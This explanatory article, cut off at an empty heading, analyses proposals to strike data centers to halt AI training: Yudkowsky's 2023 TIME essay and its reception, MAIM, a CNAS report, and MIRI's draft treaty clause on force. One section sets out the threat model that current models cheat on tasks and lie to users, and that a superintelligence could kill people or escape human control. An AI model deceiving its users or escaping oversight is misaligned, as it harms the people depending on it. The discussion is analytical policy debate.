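# Calls to use military force against unsanctioned AI training

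## What is being threatened, and why data centers are the target

Since 2023, several writers and research institutes have argued that states should be willing to attack data centers, or should prepare to, to stop the training of AI systems that they consider intolerably dangerous. The idea reached a wide public through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes as a last resort. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also written at MIRI, turned the same idea into a clause of a draft treaty.

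Other papers discuss military force without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will attack a rival's data centers rather than let that rival become the only one to build an AI that outperforms humans at everything. They named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials rehearse scenarios in which the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching human-level AI.

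The target in all of these texts is much the same: a large building full of computer chips. These buildings matter so much because of how developers make AI models.

### What a training run is

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, hundreds of billions to trillions of them according to Scher and colleagues. A program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It starts with more or less arbitrary values. It then runs the model on a vast amount of text and other data, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. A *training run* is one such computation from start to finish, and *frontier training* produces the most capable models of its day.

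The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. An Nvidia H100, the industry's usual reference chip, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the number format Scher and colleagues use for the comparison. At that speed, one H100 would need about 128 years. Two thousand of them, working at half their peak speed, would need about 47 days. Developers therefore use thousands of chips, and because the chips constantly exchange results, it is easiest to put them in one place with very fast connections between them.

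Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, each being the quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a rule requires monitoring or forbids training. It is a proxy for how dangerous a model will be, which nobody can measure beforehand. Scher and colleagues concede that no one knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

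The runs might eventually produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, or *superintelligence* (ASI), which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and to make ASI arrive sooner, because an AI that could do the work of AI researchers would speed up the research. For legal purposes, their draft defines ASI as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is hard to see how an inspector could safely test for that, which helps explain why the draft's working rules rely on counts of operations and chips instead.

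### The physical footprint

The research organization Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The site's computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

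Almost all of this power turns into heat, which large data centers remove with chillers and cooling towers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), this equipment is very hard to hide. Analysts measure it on satellite images, check the measurements against building permits and company statements, and infer how much power the site can use. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its estimates for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

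A site of this kind also cannot be moved, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, and found that builders took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to a full gigawatt. The CNAS report, quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions that Iranian missiles have already hit data centers of Amazon's cloud business, in a conflict that had nothing to do with stopping AI training.

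Software can't be targeted this way, because a training method can be described in a research paper and a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy to another continent. Once it has been copied, bombing the data center where it was trained would destroy the chips but not the model. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous systems before training ends, since afterwards governments would have to control every computer able to run them.

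This picture of training as visible and fragile needs some correction, because satellites can show a data center's capacity but not how it is being used. Epoch AI notes that companies may experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers in the same data center, and a whole site need not work on a single run. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to the chips to determine what they are being used for, at least until the chips contain tamper-resistant monitoring.

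Outsiders also do not see every site. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States. China's are smaller, as far as outsiders can tell. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest by that measure. Data centers that use less than 100 megawatts are harder to find. Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, which now has about 946 megawatts. At that ratio, the two thousand H100-equivalents in the DeepSeek example would need only about 1.4 megawatts. The very largest runs are therefore conspicuous, but a run that was close to the frontier at the start of 2025 would fit into an inconspicuous building.

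The computation needed to reach a given level of capability is also shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. They treat this as a reason to restrict research as well as chips. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on the threat of airstrikes, because the threat works best against projects that have to be enormous.

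### Why some people fear extinction and others do not

Calls to use force rest on the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that training, not a programmer, shapes a model's behavior, and that no one can reliably tell from the weights why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Developers therefore have no direct way to give a model a goal. They can only train it and see how it behaves, and today's models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They argue that a system with such flaws and abilities far beyond ours might kill people deliberately, for example to prevent them from building a competing AI, or incidentally, while pursuing a goal that did not include human survival. Humans would not get a second attempt, because they could not take back control from a system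 that outmatched them in everything.

One can reject this conclusion by doubting any of its steps. Present methods may stall before they reach superintelligence. If they do not, developers may still learn to control stronger models gradually, by fixing failures that are harmful but survivable. Even a very intelligent system would need equipment, money and time without interference to kill eight billion people. Similarly, CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. A commentary from CNAS (2025) recommends humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do to humanity.

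Numerical estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% that same year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. Yudkowsky's estimate is among the highest. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, a reporter recalls that he gave a figure of 99.5% at their first meeting.

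These people were not all answering the same question. A catastrophe for civilization is not the same as extinction, and the survey figure is conditional on a technology that may never arrive. All the figures except Yudkowsky's come from a collection that Scher and colleagues assembled to support a halt. The survey is also three years old, and the field has changed a good deal since. The figures are informed guesses, but they do show that a risk of about ten percent is a common opinion among people who build these systems, though far from a consensus.

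### Distinctions the debate tends to blur

A *kinetic strike* physically destroys its target with missiles or bombs. *Sabotage* here means a cyberattack or covert damage, which the attacker can often deny. The CNAS report, as quoted by TechRadar, sharply distinguishes cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", from kinetic attacks, which would "carry the most escalation risk". Discussions of MAIM often use "sabotage" for both, so a reader who finds it plausible that great powers will hack one another's training runs can seem to have agreed that they will bomb one another's data centers.

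The distinction between *preventive* and *pre-emptive* attack is similarly blurred. A pre-emptive attack forestalls a blow that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive one removes a danger expected later. The MIRI draft refers to pre-emptive action, but its terms require the forbidden development work to be imminent, rather than an attack, and a half-trained model is not normally about to attack anyone. Most strikes on a training run would therefore be preventive in the ordinary sense. The exception would be a strike on a run that was about to produce something uncontrollable, but outsiders would find it very hard to know that a run was that close.

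*Deterring* an act means threatening a penalty so that nobody commits it, while *punishing* it means imposing the penalty afterwards. If deterrence works, no strike takes place. A strike on a project already under way is strictly neither, since its purpose is to stop the project regardless of how its owners responded to the threat. The MIRI draft requires attacks to cease once the danger is gone, which rules out retribution, and Scher and colleagues also describe the prospect of attack as the core of a deterrence regime. A policy can aim both to stop projects and to deter them, but evidence that a strike would disable a data center does not show that the threat of one would have kept anybody from building it.

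Last, a state may use force to uphold a limit that also binds itself, or to keep a rival behind. Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions, even for governments and militaries, and the MIRI draft would bind the United States and China first of all. CNAS considers how the United States might stop China, but it also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, so it is not advising the United States to give up the technology. MAIM sets no common limit, but it exposes every contender to attack, the United States as much as China. The bombing would be the same in each case, but the proposals differ in whether the country under attack had been offered a restraint that its attacker also accepted.

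The table compares the proposals on these points. MAIM is primarily a prediction of what states will do. The CNAS report recommends that officials examine the option listed in the table, but it does not recommend an attack.

| Proposal | Who may strike | Whom | For what | Under what authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | Countries in the moratorium, with nuclear-armed allies accepting some risk of nuclear war | A country outside the agreement | Building a large cluster of AI chips | A multinational agreement that the target never joined |
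| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Any state that is party to it | Any state or other actor, party or not | Work toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits | The treaty itself, with an appeal to self-defense under the UN Charter and review by an executive council |
| MAIM, in the restatement by Delaney | Any rival great power | A state racing to build superintelligence alone | The race itself | None beyond the attacker's own fear for its security |
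| CNAS report | The United States | China | Developing AGI | A national decision, without a treaty |

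## Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME and the first reactions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little, and TIME published his reply on 29 March.

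Yudkowsky wrote that researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. Making a superhuman system safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could take at least half as long. He argued that researchers could not rely on the usual trial and error because they would have only one attempt. On this view, a six-month pause would be nearly useless, and governments would have to maintain a halt for decades. The rest of the essay is about how they might do it.

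### The halt he proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train large models), with no exemptions, even for their own armed forces. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on biology problems and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters. Governments would also track every GPU sold and make agreements with one another to keep forbidden work from moving abroad.

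Yudkowsky also wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and to lower the cap over the years as better algorithms achieved the same result with less computation. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year just to hold capabilities constant. A cluster that complied at first could therefore exceed the cap a few years later, even if its owner added no chips.

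If the United States adopted the policy first, Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. In an interview recorded the day after publication, he said he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt such a policy. Friends changed his mind about proposing it by telling him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology.

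### The sentence about airstrikes

Yudkowsky discussed military attack in a single sentence. He wrote that if intelligence indicated that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky described a country outside the agreement as violating the moratorium, which makes sense only if a rule agreed among some states also binds the others. Most of the later argument about the essay concerns this assumption.

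Yudkowsky's proposal would allow an attack once construction was under way, even if no training run had begun. Since the largest data centers take a year or more to build, the attackers might act long before there was a model to worry about. That would be early enough to prevent a dangerous run, but it is also when outsiders can least tell what the owner intends, because a half-built cluster might later train a forbidden model or just serve customers. Yudkowsky named intelligence reports as the evidence but did not say how certain they had to be. He did not mention warnings, negotiations or sanctions before the attack, although several of his defenders assumed that all of these would come first.

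Yudkowsky treated any breach of the moratorium as worse than any conflict short of nuclear war, even if the cluster was only slightly over the limit on computing power. This follows from his belief that everyone would die if anyone succeeded in building a superhuman AI. Someone who thinks a given cluster would very probably do no harm doesn't have that reason to prefer a shooting conflict.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to use force against countries outside an international agreement on AI training. No such agreement existed in 2023, so the proposal had no immediate target. He did not suggest attacking any data center then in operation, and wanted governments to close those themselves.

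A few lines later, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should tell one another openly that they put averting extinction scenarios from AI ahead of averting an all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if they had to in order to make large training runs less of a danger.

A government could accept some risk of a nuclear exchange without agreeing that preventing extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a full exchange. Nuclear powers already accept some such risk when they arm a country at war with another nuclear power. Agreeing to Yudkowsky's ranking would be a much larger commitment. Extinction is worse than a war with survivors, but governments would be weighing a war against a *chance* of extinction. In the same sentence, Yudkowsky also moved from extinction scenarios to large training runs, which he saw as nearly the same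 thing. To a reader who thinks most large runs are harmless, as they had been up to 2023, he was proposing to risk nuclear war to prevent something that usually does no harm. Whether the risk could be worth taking depends on probabilities, which are discussed in a later section.

### The White House briefing and the headlines

On 30 March, the day after the essay appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought it up with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary. According to the White House transcript, he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the thousand signatories of the open letter wanted. Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way.

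Doocy then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he continued, and asked whether the president worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter moved on to "a little more serious topic", the arrest of an American journalist in Russia.

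Neither of them mentioned airstrikes, an international agreement, chip tracking or nuclear war. The reporters laughed at a prediction of extinction and at the way Doocy delivered it. Nobody asked the administration what it thought of Yudkowsky's policy, so the briefing is no evidence that the administration had rejected or even considered it.

Other journalists focused on the airstrikes. Vice reported in a headline that an AI theorist preferred nuclear war to the development of advanced AI, and Futurism reported in one that an expert was calling for the bombing of data centers. Futurism was right about the bombing, but its headline omitted that the strikes would enforce an agreement among states against a country defying it. Someone who read only the headline might have pictured attacks on the data centers of American companies. Vice was closer to the text than Yudkowsky's defenders tend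 to allow, because he did rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. But its headline replaced extinction with advanced AI in general, which most people consider a different thing, though he hardly does. The Decoder, an AI news site, later wrote of his calls for "authorizing military strikes on rogue data centers". This is a fair summary, except that it does not mention that the rogue party might be a state that had never accepted the agreement.

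Yudkowsky has complained about the coverage ever since. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) accused opponents of inventing a quotation in which he called for bombing data centers. He recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the piece, but he thought he had phrased that part carefully enough that nobody could read it as describing a man with a truck bomb attacking one data center while all the others kept running. He is right about people who put words he never wrote in quotation marks. But "bombing" seems a fair paraphrase if the writer also says who would do the bombing and when.

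### Conventional weapons and plain warnings

In 2023 Yudkowsky replied on Twitter to the coverage, saying that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone. He argued that states should be willing to destroy a dangerous data center by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He used "risk of nuclear exchange" to mean the risk that the other side would start one. He thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense.

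He also used a hypothetical example to explain why governments should announce all this beforehand. In it, Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that a large training run could kill their entire populations. Russia stays out of their agreement, starts building a large cluster, and threatens to answer any conventional attack on it with nuclear weapons. If Russia's leaders expect this threat to make the allies back down, they will keep building. But if the allies fear the cluster too much to back down, they will attack anyway, and Russia will have to launch its weapons or admit that it was bluffing. Russia's misjudgment of the allies would bring both sides to the edge of nuclear war. If its leaders had known that the threat would fail, they would have had much less reason to start building. Yudkowsky added that this holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger of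 AI, because Russia has to predict how they will behave.

The argument works for a coalition that really would attack, which does better to say so early and plainly. But Yudkowsky assumed the coalition's resolve, and the Russians in his example would have good reason to doubt it, because the allies would be choosing between a nuclear attack that Russia had promised and a disaster that many experts consider unlikely. If Russia meant its promise as seriously as the allies meant theirs, even perfect clarity on both sides would not be enough to prevent war unless one side gave way.

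His historical examples have a similar weakness. His 2026 essay mentions a view that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler read Britain's warnings himself and mistook diplomatic courtesy for softness. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If the commenter is right, Hitler understood the warnings but did not believe them, so plainer wording would have helped little.

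The 2026 essay gives a new example in which North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Yudkowsky wrote that the United States and China should first try diplomacy, telling North Korea that it is terrifying them and that they will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it shuts it down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for North Korea. If it did, he would still consider the strike right, because the alternative was to let one state break an arrangement that protected all life on Earth. He kept his 2023 position but added some details that the TIME essay had left out, including a warning, a chance to comply, and a more clearly suspicious target.

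In a podcast shortly before the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world could ever get to a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if the Russians built too big a cluster. In 2026 he listed "nuking datacenters" among the quotations that he said his opponents had fabricated. A reader brought up the podcast remark in the comments under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and another reader supplied the retraction that Yudkowsky had already published on Twitter. He explained there that he had been improvising and picturing a world that had survived, without thinking through a policy for getting to it. "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example," he wrote. The retraction makes his position since then clear, but the original remark gave critics some basis for associating him with nuclear strikes.

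Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, was the best-known response from the industry. Andreessen is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He compared the people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition, who included both sincere believers and bootleggers who stood to profit from the ban. He wrote that the believers went as far as to advocate airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had by then explained that he was advocating a policy that accepted some risk of nuclear war, not the war itself, but Andreessen left out this distinction. Andreessen also argued that the belief in extinction was unscientific because nobody could say what observation would refute it, and that its holders would accept violence and death on a large scale to avert a danger they could not demonstrate. This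 objection also applies to the position Yudkowsky had clarified, and any government considering a strike would have to answer it, whatever it thought of Andreessen's financial interest.

### State force and private violence

Several critics in 2023 said that Yudkowsky had called for violence. He replied that every law rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he said, may require a war or sanctions that starve families. He had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein that a decent writer admits such consequences openly, and he thought critics were punishing him for doing so. He argued that people who say they oppose violence normally mean unlawful violence and do not intend to condemn the police. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong.

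The distinction became much more pressing in April 2026. Authorities accused 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama of throwing an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). According to court documents, Moreno-Gama had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". After the attack, Yudkowsky restated the distinction at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

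This time Yudkowsky defined lawful force by whether people can foresee it. In a state that functions well, he argued, force comes from a short list of known sources, and anyone can learn the rules and stay out of trouble, for instance by paying taxes. The rules may still be very unjust. His example was a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest but at least knows how to avoid the soldiers. Private violence has no such list or rules, which is why it frightens people more. He wanted the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and he wanted it to be the only force Altman had to fear.

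He then argued that private violence would fail in any case, because a ban that does not hold everywhere accomplishes nothing. A superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California as surely as one built next door. If an attacker ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips. If the head of a laboratory resigned for reasons of conscience, the owners would find a replacement. In his view, shutting down five percent of the world's AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save five percent of people.

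This also explains how he can support an airstrike on a data center but oppose setting off a bomb at one. The airstrike would come after a ban was in force nearly everywhere and would stop the one project that threatened to undo it, while the bomb would hit one site among many and leave the rest working. On his premises, this difference limits his proposal considerably. A strike on a single country's data centers today, with no ban anywhere, would fail his test for the same reason the Molotov cocktail did.

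Readers disputed parts of this. One thought that Yudkowsky underestimated the value of delay, since lawfully closing a leading laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or improve safety. Others were uneasy that he had argued at such length that terrorism would not work, when he could have said that it was wrong. The argument that terrorism is futile persuades only people who agree that it would fail, so someone who believed an attack would gain valuable time would also need to hear that it was wrong.

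Two more readers accepted that predictable force is better than chaotic force, but denied that force becomes predictable just because a state uses it. One, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Such force is lawful on paper, but nobody can avoid it. The other argued that the English Parliament's war against Charles I was justified mainly because Parliament kept to rules that the Crown was breaking, rather than because of Parliament's official standing.

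The same doubt applies to the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. A government could avoid a strike only if it knew how large a cluster was too large, what evidence would count against it, and who would decide. Yudkowsky's essay specified none of this, and it called for the limit to be lowered over time. People who worked in the data center or lived near it could do little to avoid the strike, because they would have no say in what their government built. By the standard Yudkowsky later set out, his first proposal fell short of lawful force. To meet that standard, it would have needed the specific limits and procedures that a treaty can provide.

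His allies have largely adopted the distinction. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction from AI have condemned violence for years, except what the state needs to enforce the law. That exception is easy to accept within one country, where citizens and police live under the same law, but it is less clear what it covers when a coalition of foreign air forces does the enforcing.

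### Was it ordinary treaty enforcement?

Most of Yudkowsky's defenders have said that he merely described how any serious treaty works. Shapira made this case in April 2026 in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate with the AI engineer John Alioto on the program Shapira hosts. He argued that every proposal for government ends in force if someone flouts the rules for long enough, and that a strictly enforced treaty involves no violence until a rogue actor chooses to break it and so brings the consequences on itself.

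Alioto believed that the TIME essay was violent rhetoric and had helped create the climate in which somebody attacked Altman's home. He also told Shapira, who had described airstrikes on a violator of a treaty that the world had voted for democratically, that this misstated Yudkowsky's position, and he complained that the essay made no exception for countries that had not signed. Alioto was right about the wording, because the state in Yudkowsky's sentence is "outside the agreement" and so cannot have violated it. Shapira was defending a milder policy than the one in TIME. However, a conditional proposal addressed to governments is weak evidence for Alioto's claim about the attack.

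In 2023, defenders of the essay tried to address the problem of states that refused to join an agreement. One suggested that a state that never joined the Biological Weapons Convention but openly built such weapons would expect a response from the members, possibly up to military force. Others thought the question would seldom arise, because once the great powers had agreed to stop, a small country would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions without military force. This may be true of small countries, but it does not address Yudkowsky's own example, which was Russia.

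Critics answered that treaties do not normally authorize their members to attack non-members. An alliance such as NATO provides for force against an outsider only after the outsider has attacked one of the allies. Yudkowsky agreed that most international agreements bind only those who sign them and that an alliance prepared to strike an outsider for dangerous behavior would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Some of his defenders added Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to a war.

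These cases show that a state can destroy a facility in another country without facing major retaliation. But both times a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons, so the cases are a poor guide to a strike on Russia. Israel also acted on its own judgment of its security, not to enforce a treaty. A later section covers whether that was lawful.

Yudkowsky had a practical reason for applying his plan to countries that had not joined it. He wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, because a single refusal would defeat it. With a coalition willing to strike non-members, he argued, humanity might survive even if Russia stayed out. The willingness to strike non-members was therefore both the most unusual part of his proposal and the most essential. One critic compared the proposal with the effort to contain nuclear weapons. Experts had feared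 that these would spread much further than they did, and governments sometimes used force to prevent it, but they never signed a treaty to bomb any country they suspected of building a reactor.

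## Force as a clause in a treaty

In 2025, MIRI drafted a treaty that would let its members use force against anyone they suspect of building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would cause human extinction. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, many people, including members of both houses of Congress, then asked which laws would help. MIRI's technical governance team wrote the treaty in response, and the full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book online. The drafters call it an illustration, admit that they are not well versed in international law, and expect governments to spread its contents over several treaties.

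Most of the fifteen articles in MIRI's proposed treaty are about counting and inspecting. Members would stop large training runs, move their AI chips into buildings monitored by a new International Superintelligence Agency, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. The use of force is covered near the end, in *Article XII*, "Protective Actions", which has nine paragraphs, compared with the one sentence Yudkowsky gave airstrikes in 2023.

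### What Article XII permits

The article begins by invoking self-defense. Its drafters reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, that Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense, and that the danger may grow so fast that states have to act pre-emptively. A later section covers whether this argument holds in law.

A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state, or anyone else, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The treaty does not define credible evidence, and only the government that wants to act has to find it credible. A definition in Article II makes the standard easier to meet by requiring members to assume that anyone who trains a model above the permitted size without the agency's authorization is aiming for superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show that such a training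 run is taking place but does not have to prove its purpose, which would often be impossible. Under this rule, a company training an oversized translation model without permission would also count as trying to build superintelligence.

Force is supposed to be a last resort. Members must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article sets no minimum time for any of these, does not require members to try all of them, and waives the whole requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since its first paragraph describes threats from superintelligence as fast-moving, a government that wanted to act quickly could easily claim the exemption.

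The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Any measure a member chooses must be necessary and proportionate. The article does not limit the type of weapon or set a special rule for a target that has nuclear weapons, even though that case made Yudkowsky's essay notorious. Attackers must keep harm to civilians and essential services low only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

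Several clauses are meant to keep a strike from turning into a war of conquest. A member may not use a Protective Action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. It also may not annex or permanently occupy land, though temporary occupation seems to be allowed. The attacker does not have to publish its evidence, but when the action begins, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains the action's protective purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, sets out the conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once they are met.

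The attack must end if the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, if the chips have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or if the attacker tells the agency that the threat has abated. Other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Afterwards, the treaty's Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

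### The attacker decides, and the council reviews

Any member, not only the great powers, may decide to strike without permission. The council can recommend Protective Actions at the end of a dispute procedure, but members do not have to wait for the procedure to finish. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for it, hoping that governments would wait. They concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

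That is realistic, but it weakens the promise not to retaliate. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and at the time of an attack, only the attacker has judged whether it meets them. A member whose data center had just been destroyed could declare the attack disproportionate, retaliate, and claim to be complying with the treaty.

If the council later finds against the attacker, it can require extra monitoring of the attacker's AI work, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. These remedies are meant for countries that break the limits on AI, and they are poorly suited to a wrongful bombing. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention compensation for the victims.

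In the book's version, the council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones. It decides by simple majority and nobody has a veto, so eight votes could condemn an American strike. In their report of November 2025, Scher and colleagues replaced this body with a council that at first consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A finding that an American strike had been unnecessary would then need American consent, because the draft doesn't require a member to step aside when its own conduct is under review. The report also dropped a requirement that the council inform a conference of all the members. The two founders would not face independent judges, though a smaller country that attacked somebody still would. Scher and colleagues made the change because, they argue, no such agreement can work without both countries,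 and powerful states will join only if it suits their security interests.

Countries that never joined have no vote. Article I reserves AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and the factories that make them, for members. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement states that members have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must assist other members' reasonable measures against the banned work, or at least not impede them. The treaty would therefore permit attacks on non-members without requiring any member to carry them out.

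As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspectors. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also pointed to the strikes on Iran, but said that nobody yet knew how effective they had been. These cases show that states attack programs they fear, but none rested on a treaty in which the members had given one another permission in advance. The only example of codified force they give is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which leaves the decision to the Security Council, whereas Article XII leaves it to any member that is convinced.

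### Leaving the treaty

A country cannot escape Article XII by withdrawing. Under MIRI's *Article XV*, a member may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a common condition in arms control treaties. During that year it must put all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under agency-approved control or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it loses its vote and its access to chips, but the ban still applies to it, and it can still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

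The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues say their requirement to disarm before leaving goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They support the idea that a former member stays liable by citing the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, by which time it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent is limited because the Council imposed sanctions, not airstrikes, and North Korea kept its weapons.

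A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would seem to have little reason to hand over its chips first. If it refused, the other members would have early warning, but they would also have a reason to attack before the year was over. A government that expected this might prefer to give no notice. Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make withdrawal difficult, which they left out to keep the draft to a minimum. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or all new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licenses. The draft therefore includes military force but not the technical measures that might make force unnecessary.

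The article would be hardest to enforce against a founding member. If China withdrew and kept its chips, the United States would probably be the only member strong enough to enforce the article against it, and doing so would risk a war between nuclear powers.

### A worked case: 20,000 smuggled chips

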